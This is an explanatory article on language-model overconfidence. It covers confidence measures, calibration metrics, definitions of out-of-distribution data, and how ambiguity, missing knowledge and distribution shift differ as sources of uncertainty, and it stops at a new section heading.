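# Overconfidence of language models on out-of-distribution tasks: telling ambiguity, missing knowledge and distribution shift apart

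## Confidence and calibration in language models

Along with a language model's answer, a user can obtain the model's confidence, a number that serves as its probability that the answer is correct. People and software rely on this number to decide whether to accept an answer, check it, or pass the question to someone else. Language models tend to be overconfident, meaning that their average confidence is higher than the share of their answers that are correct.

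*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the year in which the painter Jasper Johns commissioned the sculptor Richard Serra to make a splash piece (a work of thrown molten lead). A reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, gave 1961 with 75% confidence. The correct year is 1969. The model's steps contained no source for the date, only a guess from the two artists' biographies.

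Suppose a user asks for the date of a "splash piece" and sees only "1961, 75%". If the phrase fits more than one work and the model answered about the wrong one, the user should say which work is meant. If the question is clear but the model never learned the date, the user should look it up. If nobody has checked the model's percentages on questions about minor art commissions, the 75% may mean little and the user should ignore it. The user cannot tell from the percentage which case applies. The usual division of uncertainty into aleatoric (from the task itself) and epistemic (from the model's limits) does not help until someone works out which kind is present.

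### How a model arrives at an answer

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The program picks one token, either the most probable one or a random draw, appends it to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text. A setting called temperature controls the draw: at zero the program always takes the top token, and higher values let less probable tokens through more often. The probability of a whole answer $y$ of $L$ tokens to a prompt $x$ is then the product

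$$P(y\mid x)=\prod_{l=1}^{L}P(y_l\mid y_{<l},x),$$

where $y_{<l}$ stands for the tokens already written.

A language model assigns probabilities to the text that could come next. Interpreting these as probabilities that a claim is true always requires a further assumption.

### Four ways to read confidence

The most direct measure of confidence is the token probability of the answer, the product above. It requires no extra computation, but the provider has to expose the probabilities, and Mei and colleagues note that this is generally not the case for closed reasoning models. The product also penalizes length. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35, and twenty give 0.12, even though each token is equally probable. The standard remedy is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.9 in both cases. However, *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa,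 Mei and colleagues, 2025) points out that after a wrong first token, all the following tokens may be highly probable, so the answer as a whole looks reliable.

A model's confidence in an answer is also hard to measure because the probability is split between different wordings, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, avoided this problem by using multiple-choice questions with lettered options, so that each answer was a single token. In that format, the probabilities their largest models gave to the letters matched fairly well how often the letters were right.

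Agreement among repeated samples needs only the text of the answers. The user asks the same question several times at a temperature above zero and takes the share of samples that match the answer in meaning. The price is one extra run of the model per sample. A related measure, semantic entropy, summarizes the whole spread of answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, put two answers in the same cluster if each entails the other, and then compute

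$$SE=-\sum_{c}p_c\ln p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the probability of cluster $c$. When the model's probabilities are hidden, the share of samples in the cluster stands in for it, and Farquhar and colleagues found that this text-only version works about as well. Ten samples with one meaning give an entropy of 0, an even split between two meanings gives 0.69, and ten different meanings give 2.30. The clustering can go wrong: asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered sometimes "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998", and the method counted these as two answers.

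Strictly, semantic entropy describes a question, not an answer. In *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) distinguish uncertainty, which is a property of the question, from confidence, which is a property of one particular answer. If nine of ten samples agree and the user sees the tenth, entropy is low (0.33), but that answer deserves little confidence (0.1).

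Both measures track how much the model's output varies. Treating that variation as a probability of being right assumes that the model's sampling frequencies equal its degrees of belief. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) state this assumption explicitly in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* and note that most work on sampling makes it implicitly. Even if the assumption holds, the beliefs may be false. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has zero entropy, and *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets nearly half of the unanimous answers are wrong.

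Verbalized confidence is a number or phrase that the model writes when asked how confident it is. A typical prompt, such as the one in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), shows the question with the proposed answer and asks for a score from 0 ("completely unsure") to 100 ("absolutely certain"). The method is popular because it works with any model that returns text. But the score is also generated text, so it may reflect how people write about certainty as much as it reflects the answer, and it changes with the wording of the request. Shorinwa and colleagues say that scores typically fall between 80% and 100%, often in multiples of five. Even so, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found in *Just Ask for Calibration* that for the chat models of the time, which had been further trained on human ratings, the stated numbers usually matched accuracy better than token probabilities did.

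Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True), in which a model is shown its own answer and prompted to judge whether it is true or false. The confidence is the probability of the token "True", so the method requires a second run and access to at least that probability. However, the name covers more than one procedure. Liu and colleagues class P(True) among methods that need access to the model's internals, while Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, class it among those that need only text. In some studies, "P(True)" is a number the model writes in a second call, which makes it a form of verbalized confidence.

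Verbalized confidence and P(True) need not behave like probabilities. Matta and colleagues collected sixteen answers from one 30-billion-parameter model to each of 1,500 short factual questions and added up the confidence across the different answers to each question. Only one answer can be right, so the total should be 1. On average, it differed from 1 by 5.1 for verbalized confidence and by 4.1 for P(True). Scored separately, several incompatible answers each received near-certain confidence. The shares of samples that give each answer add up to 1 by construction.

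### Calibration, ranking and a worked example

Confidence is calibrated when it agrees with accuracy: of the answers given 80% confidence, 80% are correct, and the same holds at every other level. No finite test can check every level, so expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence and averages the gaps:

$$ECE=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\bigr|,$$

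where $n_b$ of the $N$ answers fall in bin $b$. Zero is perfect. The figure depends on the bins. Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, while ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used ten of equal width, so ECE values from different papers are only roughly comparable. Wide bins can also hide errors. If half the answers in a bin have 60% confidence and 80% accuracy, and the other half have 80% confidence and 60% accuracy, the bin shows no gap at all.

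The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the mean of $(p_i-y_i)^2$, where $p_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$ and $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and a constant confidence of 50% always scores 0.25. Statisticians call it a proper scoring rule because forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only how confidence scores rank answers. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance. Halving every confidence score does not change AUROC.

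Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets four right. Four answers have 95% confidence, and three of them are correct. Three have 85%, and one is correct. The last three have 75%, and all are wrong. Mean confidence is 86%, while accuracy is 40%. The gaps between confidence and accuracy in the three groups are 20, 52 and 75 points, which average (weighted by group size) to an ECE of 0.46. AUROC compares each of the four correct answers with each of the six wrong ones. In these 24 pairs, the correct answer has the higher confidence 18 times, ties 5 times and has the lower confidence once. Counting each tie as half, AUROC is 20.5/24, or 0.85. The model's confidence therefore ranks correct answers above wrong ones well, although it is far too high as an estimate of accuracy.

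One way to replace these scores is to assign 40% to every answer. Another is to keep the model's order but change each percentage to the accuracy of its group, so that 95% becomes 75%, 85% becomes 33% and 75% becomes 0%.

| Score | Mean confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Constant 40% | 0.40 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Model's order, corrected percentages | 0.40 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.85 |

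The constant is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to check. It even has a better Brier score than the model, although the model's scores do help identify which answers are more likely to be wrong. Careful studies therefore report a ranking measure alongside a calibration measure.

The corrected scores show that this kind of overconfidence can be corrected without changing the model, given the right answers to enough similar questions. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a single fitted number, was the simplest such correction and often the most effective. The correction works on new questions only if confidence relates to accuracy in the same way as it did on the questions used for fitting.

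Good ranking can also accompany probabilities that are far too high outside toy examples. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated at least 50% likely to resolve, and then attempt them. These probabilities concern a future attempt rather than a finished answer, but calibration is calculated the same way. Of the 87 problems that survived an audit, the model solved 9, or 10%, against a mean stated probability of 62%. ECE was 0.51 and the Brier score was 0.35, whereas a constant prediction of 10% would have had a Brier score of 0.09. The ranking was still informative, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated 75% or higher (24%), against 7% of the rest. Part of the gap between stated probability and success rate probably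 comes from the selection, since choosing problems that the model rates as solvable favors those it overrates.

### Overconfidence belongs to a set of questions

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) defines overconfidence over a set of questions as mean confidence minus accuracy. Across eleven models and six question sets, mean confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%, so overconfidence was 9 percentage points. The sign of this difference distinguishes overconfidence from underconfidence, but ECE uses the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy, so an underconfident model can have the same ECE as an overconfident one.

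By this definition, a single answer cannot be overconfident. A calibrated model is wrong on a quarter of the answers it gives with 75% confidence, and "1961" might be one of those. Showing overconfidence would require many answers at that confidence level, with fewer than three quarters of them correct.

Measuring calibration also requires a fair choice of questions. Matta and colleagues give the extreme case of keeping only the questions a model got wrong, where any confidence above zero is too high even if the score is calibrated on the full set. Calibration differs between ordinary subsets too. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite severely overconfident when it had to recall a specific word from a well-known book, and slightly underconfident on questions nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a certain Madrid kiosk on a certain day.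 Averaging over both kinds of question obscures these opposite errors.

Errors in the answer key can also make a model look overconfident, because correct answers given with high confidence are counted as wrong. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, checked by hand every answer that automatic scoring had marked wrong on 100 trivia questions. Fixing the marking errors raised accuracy by four points for one model and three for the other.

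A confident tone doesn't show that a language model assigns its answer a high probability. Farquhar and colleagues asked Meta's Llama 2 Chat 70B for the function of the protein stard10. In different samples, the model answered that the protein regulates the mTOR pathway, that it controls cell movement, and that it controls meiotic recombination. It stated each answer as fact, so a reader who saw only one would have thought the model was sure, even though its answers varied widely. Measuring overconfidence therefore requires a numerical measure of confidence.

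The best confidence measure also depends on the questions. On the 99 trivia questions that Meyer and colleagues kept, verbalized confidence separated right from wrong answers very well (AUROC 0.96 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.94 for Claude Sonnet 5), while agreement with three extra samples did worse (0.77 and 0.79). These figures are imprecise because each model made only eight or nine errors. Matta and colleagues tested a smaller model on harder factual questions and found the reverse, with an AUROC of 0.83 for agreement among sixteen samples and below 0.60 for both verbalized confidence and P(True). The number of samples probably explains some of the reversal. With three extra samples, agreement can take only four values, so many right and wrong answers tie. On four of DeepSeek's nine errors, all three extra samples matched the original answer.

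## What counts as out-of-distribution for a language model

Confidence scores that work on one set of questions can fail on another, and researchers often explain the failure by calling the new questions out-of-distribution. The term comes from earlier machine learning, where developers trained a model on one collection of labelled examples and wanted to know whether it would work on examples from a different source.

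*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines test data as in-distribution when inputs $x$ and their correct outputs $y$ occur together with the same probabilities as in training, and as out-of-distribution otherwise. Since $P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)$, a shift can come from a change in how often inputs occur, $P(x)$, in which outputs are correct for a given input, $P(y\mid x)$, or in both.

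In covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct answer to each input stays the same:

$$P_{\text{train}}(x)\neq P_{\text{test}}(x),\qquad P_{\text{train}}(y\mid x)=P_{\text{test}}(y\mid x).$$

If the training questions are in edited English and users type "wots the capital of france", the answer is still Paris.

In concept shift, which Tamang and colleagues also call semantic shift, the relation between input and answer changes:

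$$P_{\text{train}}(y\mid x)\neq P_{\text{test}}(y\mid x).$$

The correct answer for a given input can change, whether or not the distribution of inputs changes as well. The answer to "How many countries use the euro?" was 20 until the end of 2025 and has been 21 since Bulgaria joined on 1 January 2026. Similarly, if a negative word becomes positive slang, a classifier trained on older reviews will mistake praise for complaint.

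Good results on the training distribution do not guarantee good results after either kind of shift. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the error of a model $f$ in use as

$$R_Q(f)=R_P(f)+\Delta_{P\to Q}(f),$$

where $P$ is the training distribution, $Q$ is the distribution in use, and $\Delta$ is the cost of the change. A test set from $P$ estimates only the first term. Zhao then shows that nothing limits the second term without some assumption that links $P$ to $Q$. Take inputs that never occur in training but do occur in use, and imagine two worlds with identical training data and opposite correct answers to the new inputs. A learner that has only the training data produces the same model in both worlds, so in at least one of them the model is wrong. A model whose training data end in 2023 is in this position when a user asks about euro membership in 2026.

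### Why the definition transfers poorly

The textbook way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to estimate $P_{\text{train}}(x)$ and flag every input whose probability falls below a threshold. *LUNA* (2023), a framework for analyzing language models, describes this rule but notes that it is hard to apply to large language models because their training data are often inaccessible or too large to explore. Zhao calls the pretraining mixture "usually opaque and uncontrolled" and adds that a model can look robust simply because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data.

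Whether a question is out-of-distribution depends on the data one compares it with and on which feature one compares (its wording, its format, its topic or the fact it asks for). Even with full access to the training data, one would still have to choose the feature. Almost any prompt longer than a few sentences is a string that nobody has written before, so exact matching would put nearly everything outside the training data, while matching by broad topic would put nearly everything inside it.

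### Three reference sets

A task can be out-of-distribution for a language model relative to at least three sets of data. Pretraining data are the web pages, books and code from which the model learns to predict text. Post-training data are the much smaller set of instructions, sample answers and human ratings that developers then use to turn the model into an assistant. Calibration data are questions with known answers, used to adjust a confidence score, for example by temperature scaling.

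The consequences depend on which dataset a question falls outside. If it falls outside the pretraining data, the model may never have been trained on the fact needed to answer it. If it falls outside the post-training data, the model may have learned the fact but still respond badly, because it learned how to respond from other kinds of requests. If it falls outside the data used to fit confidence, the answer may be good, but nobody has checked whether the model's confidence percentage is accurate for that kind of question.

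Conformal prediction, as Zhao describes it, uses a set of answered questions to choose a cutoff, then returns every candidate answer that passes it, so that the returned set contains the correct answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The guarantee, which Zhao calls "distribution-free but not distribution-shift-free", holds for any distribution as long as the answered questions and the new ones both come from it. Under covariate shift, weighting each answered question by $Q(x)/P(x)$ can restore the guarantee, but estimating that ratio for text brings back the original problem of measuring unfamiliarity.

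A bank might take a general model, fine-tune it on past customer chats, and calibrate its confidence on a thousand answered questions about cards and loans. One customer then asks which city the poet Dante was born in. Another asks what the bank charges to replace a lost card, a fee that appears only in its internal documents and chats.

| Reference set | Dante's birthplace | Card replacement fee |
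|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Inside | Outside |
| Post-training data (customer chats) | Outside | Inside |
| Data for fitting confidence (cards and loans) | Outside | Inside |

The model will very likely give the correct answer, "Florence", but the bank has no evidence that its corrected percentages apply to questions about poets. It does have that evidence for the card fee question, even though the fee was missing from pretraining.

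Some research even treats pretraining data as out-of-distribution. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) compares an input's probability under a fine-tuned model with its probability under the original pretrained model. The fine-tuning data define what is in-distribution, and the pretrained model represents language in general, which counts as out-of-distribution. By this test, the Dante question is out-of-distribution for the bank's assistant because it is ordinary text.

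### Hard, rare, recent and adversarial questions

People often use "out-of-distribution" loosely to mean hard, rare, recent or adversarial. An unfamiliar question can have any or none of these properties, and a familiar question can have any of them too.

A request for the two prime factors of a 600-digit number has a format common in textbooks. It is hard because no publicly known method is fast enough, so a wrong answer does not show that the input was unusual. By contrast, "Whit's the caipital o Fraunce?" is an easy question in an unusual form, since written Scots is uncommon in most collections of English prompts.

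A fact that appears on a single web page is rare, but it is still in the pretraining data. Rare facts are also not necessarily hard. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) compared the accuracy of models with that of people who were given the relevant Wikipedia text. The models did worst on questions about rarely mentioned facts, while the people did best on them. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that people did better on these questions because questions about obscure subjects tend to be simpler and the articles about them are shorter.

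The answer to the euro question is newer than many models' training data, but the question's wording is ordinary, so a detector that examines only inputs cannot flag it. A question about a recent date does not always require recent data. For example, a model from 2023 can work out which weekday Christmas falls on in 2026.

An adversarial question is one chosen or written to make the model fail. For example, someone might change one detail of a famous riddle so that the usual answer is wrong. Almost every phrase is familiar, and the model errs because the new riddle resembles the original. Zhao lists new styles of adversarial prompt among the shifts that language models face, alongside new dialects, laws and software tools. That is right when the style is new, but once developers add such prompts to the post-training data, they are no longer out-of-distribution relative to that data, even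 though they are still adversarial.

### Counting words and facts in the corpus

When the pretraining corpus is public, researchers can count how often something occurs in it. For each of a set of trivia questions, Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents that mention both the main entity in the question and the main entity in the answer, such as Dante and Florence. The accuracy of the open model BLOOM-176B rose from 25% on questions with about 10 such documents to above 55% on questions with about 10,000.

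To test whether the documents caused the difference, they trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents and barely changed on questions that had few, which both versions mostly got wrong.

The count requires the correct answer, so it cannot flag a question when a user asks it. Counting only the entity in the question would avoid this problem, but that simpler count no longer tracked accuracy among questions with fewer than five joint documents. Some facts about a famous subject are still obscure. The counts are also rough. When Kandpal and colleagues read one document for each of 300 questions, 33% contained the answer and another 27% contained something relevant.

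In their data, the rank correlations between these counts across five public corpora ranged from 0.87 to 0.97, so a public corpus can partly substitute for an undisclosed one, at least for trivia. Newer training sets may include licensed or machine-written text, for which the substitution works less well.

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, counted how often numbers, rather than facts, appear in the pretraining data. They asked GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers up to 50, with two solved examples in the prompt. Accuracy was 78 percentage points higher when the first number was in the most frequent tenth than when it was in the least frequent tenth. Accuracy differed by more than 20 points between problems with 24 as the first number and those with 23.

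Current models do such arithmetic easily, but the result still matters for the definition of out-of-distribution, because accuracy varied with frequency even though all the numbers were in the pretraining data. Even the "rare" ones occurred millions of times. Frequency is probably not the whole explanation, since the most common numbers probably include 1, 2 and 10, which are also the easiest to multiply by. Word counts cannot separate the effect of frequency from the effect of difficulty.

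### Comparing collections of prompts

Counting terms misses changes in what people ask for and how they phrase it. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) studies these changes with a framework named LENS. Its reference set is the post-training data, and it holds pretraining fixed by starting from the same base models each time.

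The prompts came from WildChat, a public log of a million queries to OpenAI models. Seegmiller and Preum kept the English ones and divided them by time, by user group (how early people started and how much they wrote) and by location. They fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on prompts and responses from one part of the log, then tested them on prompts from another part. They compared each model's responses with those of an "oracle", a copy of the same base model fine-tuned on the part of the log that the test prompts came from. GPT-4o judged which response was better. The study covered 192 pairings of training and test data.

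They measured the shift itself with MAUVE, which compares two collections of text using a model's embeddings (the lists of numbers by which the model represents each text). A score near 1 means the collections are alike, and a score near 0 means they differ greatly.

| How the prompts differ | MAUVE | Shifted model loses to oracle | Shifted model wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.96 | not tested | not tested |
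| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Location | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Along the time axis, measured shift and losses both grew as the gap between training and test prompts widened. Across the three axes, however, the size of the shift predicted losses poorly. The user-group splits had the smallest measured shift, but the model lost to the oracle almost as often on them as on the location splits. The design may explain part of this, because in the time splits the oracle trained on data from every month up to the test month, so both models learned from many of the same months. The user-group and location splits had no such overlap. The losses are relative, since they record which of two responses a judge preferred rather than how many answers were correct, and the study did not measure confidence.

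Perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability, hardly changed with the shifts. It was 0.0075 for prompts from a different user group and 0.0086 for a random split, so the shifted prompts were, if anything, slightly more predictable. Seegmiller and Preum suspect that pretraining on so much text makes almost any prompt fairly probable. If so, perplexity can be low even for a prompt that is far from anything in the post-training data.

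MAUVE has a different blind spot, because it depends on what the embeddings retain. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, distinguish shifts that a model's representation of the text captures from shifts that it does not. The missing information may be a detail that the representation lost, or it may never have been in the text, such as who wrote it. If $z$ is a fact about the writer, then

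$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_z P(y\mid x,z)\,P(z\mid x).$$

Suppose $x$ is "How many litres are in a gallon?" and $z$ is the writer's country. The answer is 3.79 for an American gallon and 4.55 for a British one. If the share of Americans among the people asking falls from 90% to 40%, 3.79 is the right answer for fewer of them, but the prompts are the same as before, so comparing them cannot reveal the change. Lin and colleagues show that ignoring such variables can make estimates of performance on new data too optimistic. They derive a limit on the resulting error, but it depends on how strongly the omitted variables matter, which analysts have to estimate by comparison with observable variables.

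### Typos in TinyStories

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, avoided the problem of an unknown training corpus by training their own small model, with 25 million parameters, only on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories that GPT-4 wrote. They then added typos to a chosen share of the words, one per word, by swapping neighbouring letters, replacing a character with one nearby on the keyboard or changing capitals. The model read text letter by letter, so a typo could not change how the text split into tokens. The experiment assumes that the original stories contain no typos, which is plausible for text by GPT-4, but they did not report checking this.

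Their instrument was a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe the model's internal state as a combination of a few "features" from a large stock. For the state $h$ at a given token, it produces feature strengths $z_i$ and a reconstruction $\hat h$. Familiar text should need few features and reconstruct well. The two signs of unfamiliarity go into an "energy score":

$$F(h)=\sum_i z_i\log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}+\frac{\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{s},$$

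where $p_i$ is the share of the autoencoder's training data on which feature $i$ is active, and $s$ is the median reconstruction error on those data. A feature that is active half the time adds nothing to the score, while a rarely active one adds a lot.

The number of active features rose almost linearly with the share of misspelled words, and was nearly 30% higher when every word had a typo. The mean energy score was 528 on clean stories and 569 when half the words had typos. Modern poetry scored 558 and Shakespeare 600, so by this measure correctly spelled Shakespeare was less familiar to this model than a story with half its words misspelled.

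Suresh and colleagues also compared the energy score with two older measures, entropy and Mahalanobis distance, on the same texts. Entropy measures the spread of the model's predictions. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an internal state lies from the average training state, adjusted for how much such states normally vary. With typos in 80% of words, the correlations between the three measures were between 0.37 and 0.66. With typos in 20% of words, none exceeded 0.09 in absolute value. The AUROC for telling 20%-typo text from clean text was 0.82 for the energy score, 0.76 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.57 for entropy. The measures roughly agree on obvious shifts but pick out different texts when the shift is subtle, even though the researchers controlled the shift.

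The approach requires access to a model's internals, and its results on large models are harder to interpret. For Llama 3.1 8B, the scores of clean and misspelled stories overlapped more. Suresh and colleagues judged the same typos less out-of-distribution for this model because its pretraining data probably contained many typos. The reference set also changed along with the model, because the autoencoder for Llama was trained on a million logged chats. Its score therefore compares new text with those chats, not with Llama's pretraining data.

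A fall in accuracy cannot replace these measures. Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 67% to 51% when 5% of the question words had typos. On a version of the exam designed to exclude questions that may have appeared in training data, it fell from 54% to 46% with typos in 75% of the words. Typos may therefore have caused some of the larger drop by disrupting the recall of memorized questions. They can also remove information needed to answer a question, which would make it harder for anyone.

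### Is the term empty for models trained on nearly everything?

A sceptic could accept these measurements and still object that nothing is out-of-distribution for a model whose corpus covers most of the public web, including Scots, misspellings and altered riddles. Since outsiders cannot inspect the corpus, people may also label whatever the model got wrong "out-of-distribution" after the fact. Suresh and colleagues say that truly out-of-distribution data are challenging to define for such models, which is why they built a toy model.

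The first part of the objection is wrong because a distribution depends on how often each item appears, not only on which items appear. Two collections can contain the same questions and still have different distributions if a question that makes up one in a hundred of the first makes up one in a million of the second. The frequency studies show that such differences matter, since accuracy varied greatly among facts and numbers that were all in the corpus. A larger corpus does not help with concept shift either, because a corpus that ends in 2023 cannot record what changed in 2026. *OODBench* (2026) makes a related argument about models that handle images and text. Whether an example departs from the training data depends on the example and the data, so it still departs from them when a larger model is trained on the same data.

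Post-training data and the data used to fit confidence also cover far less than "nearly everything". Their owners can count what is in them and compare that with what users ask. The bank, for example, can confirm that none of its thousand questions is about poets.

The second part of the objection is right when the reference set is an undisclosed pretraining corpus. Without a count or some other proxy, nobody can check whether a question lies outside the corpus, and inferring that it does from a wrong answer is circular. It is more informative to state what is known about the question, for example that it is in Scots, that its answer changed after the model's stated cutoff date, or that it resembles nothing in the data used to fit the confidence score.

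## Ambiguity, missing knowledge and distribution shift defined

A model's answer may be doubtful because the question is unfamiliar, because it is ambiguous, or because the model lacks the knowledge to answer it. These three sources of uncertainty have different remedies, which are the easiest way to tell them apart.

A question is ambiguous if the right answer depends on what the user means and the question leaves that open. The answer to "What is the capital of Georgia?" is Tbilisi if the user means the country and Atlanta if they mean the American state. An encyclopedia lists both capitals, so the way to find out which one the user wants is to ask. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country. It cites a finding that 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a collection of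 Google searches, are ambiguous in similar ways.

Knowledge is missing when a question is clear and has an answer, but the model has not learned the answer or cannot derive it. The year of Richard Serra's splash piece is an example. The model should look up the answer or, if it has no source, abstain.

Distribution shift means that the inputs, or the relation between inputs and correct answers, differ from those in a named reference set. If the reference set is the data used to fit a confidence score, the remedy is to distrust the score, which is not the same as lowering it. For example, if the bank's assistant gives 95% confidence in its answer about Dante's birthplace, its actual accuracy on questions about poets could be 99% or 60%.

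| Source | Remedy | What the remedy can change |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Ask the user | Which answer is right |
| Missing knowledge | Look the fact up, or abstain | The model's answer |
| Distribution shift | Distrust the score until someone tests it on similar questions | The percentage |

### Ambiguity and output variability

A clear question can have several valid answers. If a user asks for an animal that lives in the desert, a model may answer "camel" in one sample and "scorpion" in the next. Semantic entropy is then high even though every answer is correct. This is called output variability, and it needs no correction. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), the source of this example, separates it from ambiguity and missing knowledge because a system should respond differently to each.

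Other papers use "ambiguity" both for questions with several acceptable answers and for questions whose intended meaning is unclear. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) describes ambiguous prompts with multiple valid answers. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) says a storytelling prompt has many good replies because human language is ambiguous. The two cases differ in whether the user would accept any of the answers. Someone who asks for a desert animal would accept any correct example, but someone who asks for the capital of Georgia means either the country or the US state and has not said which.

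*Why Don't You Know?* compares the two conditions using three versions of each of 539 questions. The first version has several valid answers but is worded so that one is enough, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The second is rewritten so that only one of those answers is correct. The third removes context from the second until no reading is clearly more likely than another. GPT-5 drafted the questions, and people checked or rewrote every one.

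Across sixteen confidence measures and five models, output variability raised uncertainty estimates, while ambiguity lowered them. The estimates were therefore too high when any of several answers would have been right, and too low when the model should have asked what the user meant. Grouping both conditions under one label will average over these opposite errors.

Ambiguity is harder to tell apart from output variability when a request is open-ended. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, consider the request "Write a post announcing a new post-doc position", which thousands of posts would fit. This is output variability if the user would be happy with any of them, but the request is ambiguous if the user has a particular website, length and audience in mind. Since the wording is the same in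 both cases, the classification depends on what the user wants.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Risk analysts divided uncertainty into two kinds, aleatory (from the Latin for dice) and epistemic (from the Greek for knowledge), long before language models existed. Hora used the division in a 1996 paper on eliciting probabilities, with an example from hazardous waste management. *Characterization of subjective uncertainty in the 1996 performance assessment* describes its use at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a nuclear waste repository in New Mexico. The analysts classed disruptions that might happen at the site over 10,000 years as aleatory, and their inability to determine exact values for many of the inputs to their calculations as epistemic.

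Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeler sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeler sees none. They defend this distinction as practical because it shows where further work could reduce uncertainty.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with two questions: whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person might give each option 50% in both cases, but only the second question can be settled with available information, by looking up "kichwa" in a dictionary (it means head).

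Researchers usually measure the two kinds by splitting the entropy of a prediction:

$$\underbrace{H(y\mid x)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\bigl[H(y\mid x,\theta)\bigr]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{I(y;\theta\mid x)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Here $\theta$ ranges over the models that remain plausible after training. The aleatoric term is the average entropy of their separate predictions. The epistemic term, called mutual information, is how much knowing the right model would reduce the total on average. For a coin known to be fair, every plausible model predicts 50/50, so all 0.69 of the entropy is aleatoric. For "kichwa", one plausible model assigns probability 1 to "head" and the other assigns probability 1 to "tail". Each prediction has an entropy of 0, so all 0.69 is epistemic.

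Nearly everyone classes missing knowledge as epistemic uncertainty, but researchers disagree about how to classify ambiguity. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026), which concerns medical questions, treats vague user input as aleatoric uncertainty. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object that aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible by definition, whereas a user can clarify a vague question in one sentence. *Why Don't You Know?* raises the same problem and adds that output variability is not noise either, because the valid answers really differ.

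Hüllermeier and Waegeman explain why such disputes arise. In their example, two classes of data points overlap when plotted by one feature but separate completely when plotted by two. The uncertainty in the overlap is aleatoric if the model has only the first feature. Adding the second removes that uncertainty, although fitting the model then takes more data. They conclude that the two kinds of uncertainty are relative to a setting, which consists of the inputs, the outputs, the models under consideration and the distribution of the data. Similarly, adding the user's country to the question about litres in a gallon makes the answer certain.

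### Malinin and Gales's third term

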